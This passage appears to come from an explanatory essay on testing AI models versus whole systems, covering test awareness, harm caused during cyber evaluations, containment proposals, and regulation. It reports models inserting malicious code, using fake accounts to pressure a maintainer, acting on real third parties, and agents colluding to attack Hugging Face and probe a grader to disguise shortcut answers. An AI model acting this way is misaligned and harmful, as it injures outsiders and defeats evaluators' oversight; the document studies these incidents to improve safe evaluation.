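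Models can also recognise system tests. A sandbox contains invented customers, payments that never arrive and other signs that it isn't real, so a more complete test can give a model more clues. Evidence from real use, including the random audits described earlier, has an advantage here because a model's behaviour in a live conversation has real effects, even if the model believes it is being tested.

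A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. During a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

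Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises deserves less weight. A developer who discards every transcript that mentions a test would lose some of the most useful warnings.

Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in such tests, but the reason remains unclear. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

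### Harm during the test itself

Making a test more realistic can make it harder to recognise, but a realistic test can do real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had given the model internet access because an attacker would have it, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

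In other cases the connection was accidental. Even the people running a test may not know from its results that it has harmed someone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four exercises in which Claude models gained access to real third-party systems after a configuration error. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

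The largest incident began as a test of individual agents but became an unintended multi-agent experiment because OpenAI had misjudged the boundaries of the system it was testing. OpenAI was running the agents separately on hacking challenges, but they left messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. According to Lu and Bengio, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers and were trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that their results would look legitimate, although the grader checked only the answers.

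Lu (2026) explains in *Safe AI Evaluation* why such tests need different protection from deployed products. Unlike ordinary software, an agent can respond to failure by making a new plan, writing a tool or looking for another route within the same run. Evaluators may also deliberately switch off safeguards to see what the agent would do without them, just when they know least about a new model's abilities.

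Lu mainly recommends a second boundary around the sandbox that contains the agent even if it escapes the sandbox. Evaluators can then watch what it does after escaping without putting anyone else at risk. Lu also recommends recording the agent's actions through a channel it can't read, since a model that sees what its monitors have noticed may change its behaviour. Stopping a run means cancelling any tasks that the agent has scheduled or passed to other agents. These are design proposals, and Lu gives no measurements of how well they work.

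Better containment may also make a test less informative. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing about two months later, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned evaluations. The limits protect outsiders, but a model that fails an attack under them might succeed with full internet access. To conclude from such a test that a model can't carry out an attack, evaluators need to allow a wider margin for error or use a simulated internet good enough to replace the real one.

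UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) separates the failure of containment from the failure of the model. It says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, but it also examines why the model acted as it did. Both inquiries were necessary because a stronger sandbox would not have made Mythos 5 any safer to deploy elsewhere.

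### Guidance and law

Official guidance and the leading laboratories now mostly favour testing whole systems, though for different reasons. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper on comparing AI with human abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools. They expect isolating the model to become impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may not separate cleanly. A score for the model alone would also become less informative about how the product performs.

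Burnell and colleagues admit that testing a system together with its tools has drawbacks. If a system can search the internet, a history test no longer measures what it remembers. Improving a model's harness would also make the model seem more intelligent, much as a calculator might for a person. They therefore want human participants to have the same tools as the AI. They don't regard their tests as a substitute for trying a system on the work it will actually do. They think tests of separate abilities help to explain failures, while tests on that work should inform the decision to deploy.

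Singapore's AI safety institute gives more practical advice in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). It points out that the same weakness takes different forms at different levels. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay the wrong refund. It advises testers to access the system as users do, with the same tools, memory and filters, and to grade both the result and the steps that led to it. If the system leaks data, they can then test components and read the logs to find out whether the agent leaked it while using a tool or while writing its reply.

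The guidance recommends naming some failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur. If one occurs during testing, the developer must fix it and test again. This rule is sensible for failures that testers see, but it gives no assurance about failures too rare to appear in testing. Singapore AISI also acknowledges that results are hard to compare across deployments. Model tests have a practical advantage because if 10,000 shops use the same model, its developer can test it once for all of them, while each shop has to examine its own refund limits and locks.

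Anthropic's safety case combines the two kinds of evidence. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, which is a claim about the model, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment, which is largely a claim about the system. The report acknowledges that hidden abilities may be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than the company believes. It also explains that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because incidents during cyber tests, which happened in badly contained systems, changed its opinion of the models and made it less certain.

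The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to document them. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised such thresholds, arguing that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing one.

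For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act requires risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after the product is on the market. These duties are closer to the system evidence described above, but they will apply later. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

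Even then, the duties will depend mainly on a system's purpose, not its permissions. An ordinary refund agent is probably not on the high-risk list, whether its limit is $60 or $5,000. The model's developer may have to test the model for systemic risks, but the shop will have to decide for itself whether to test the safeguard on the refund tool.
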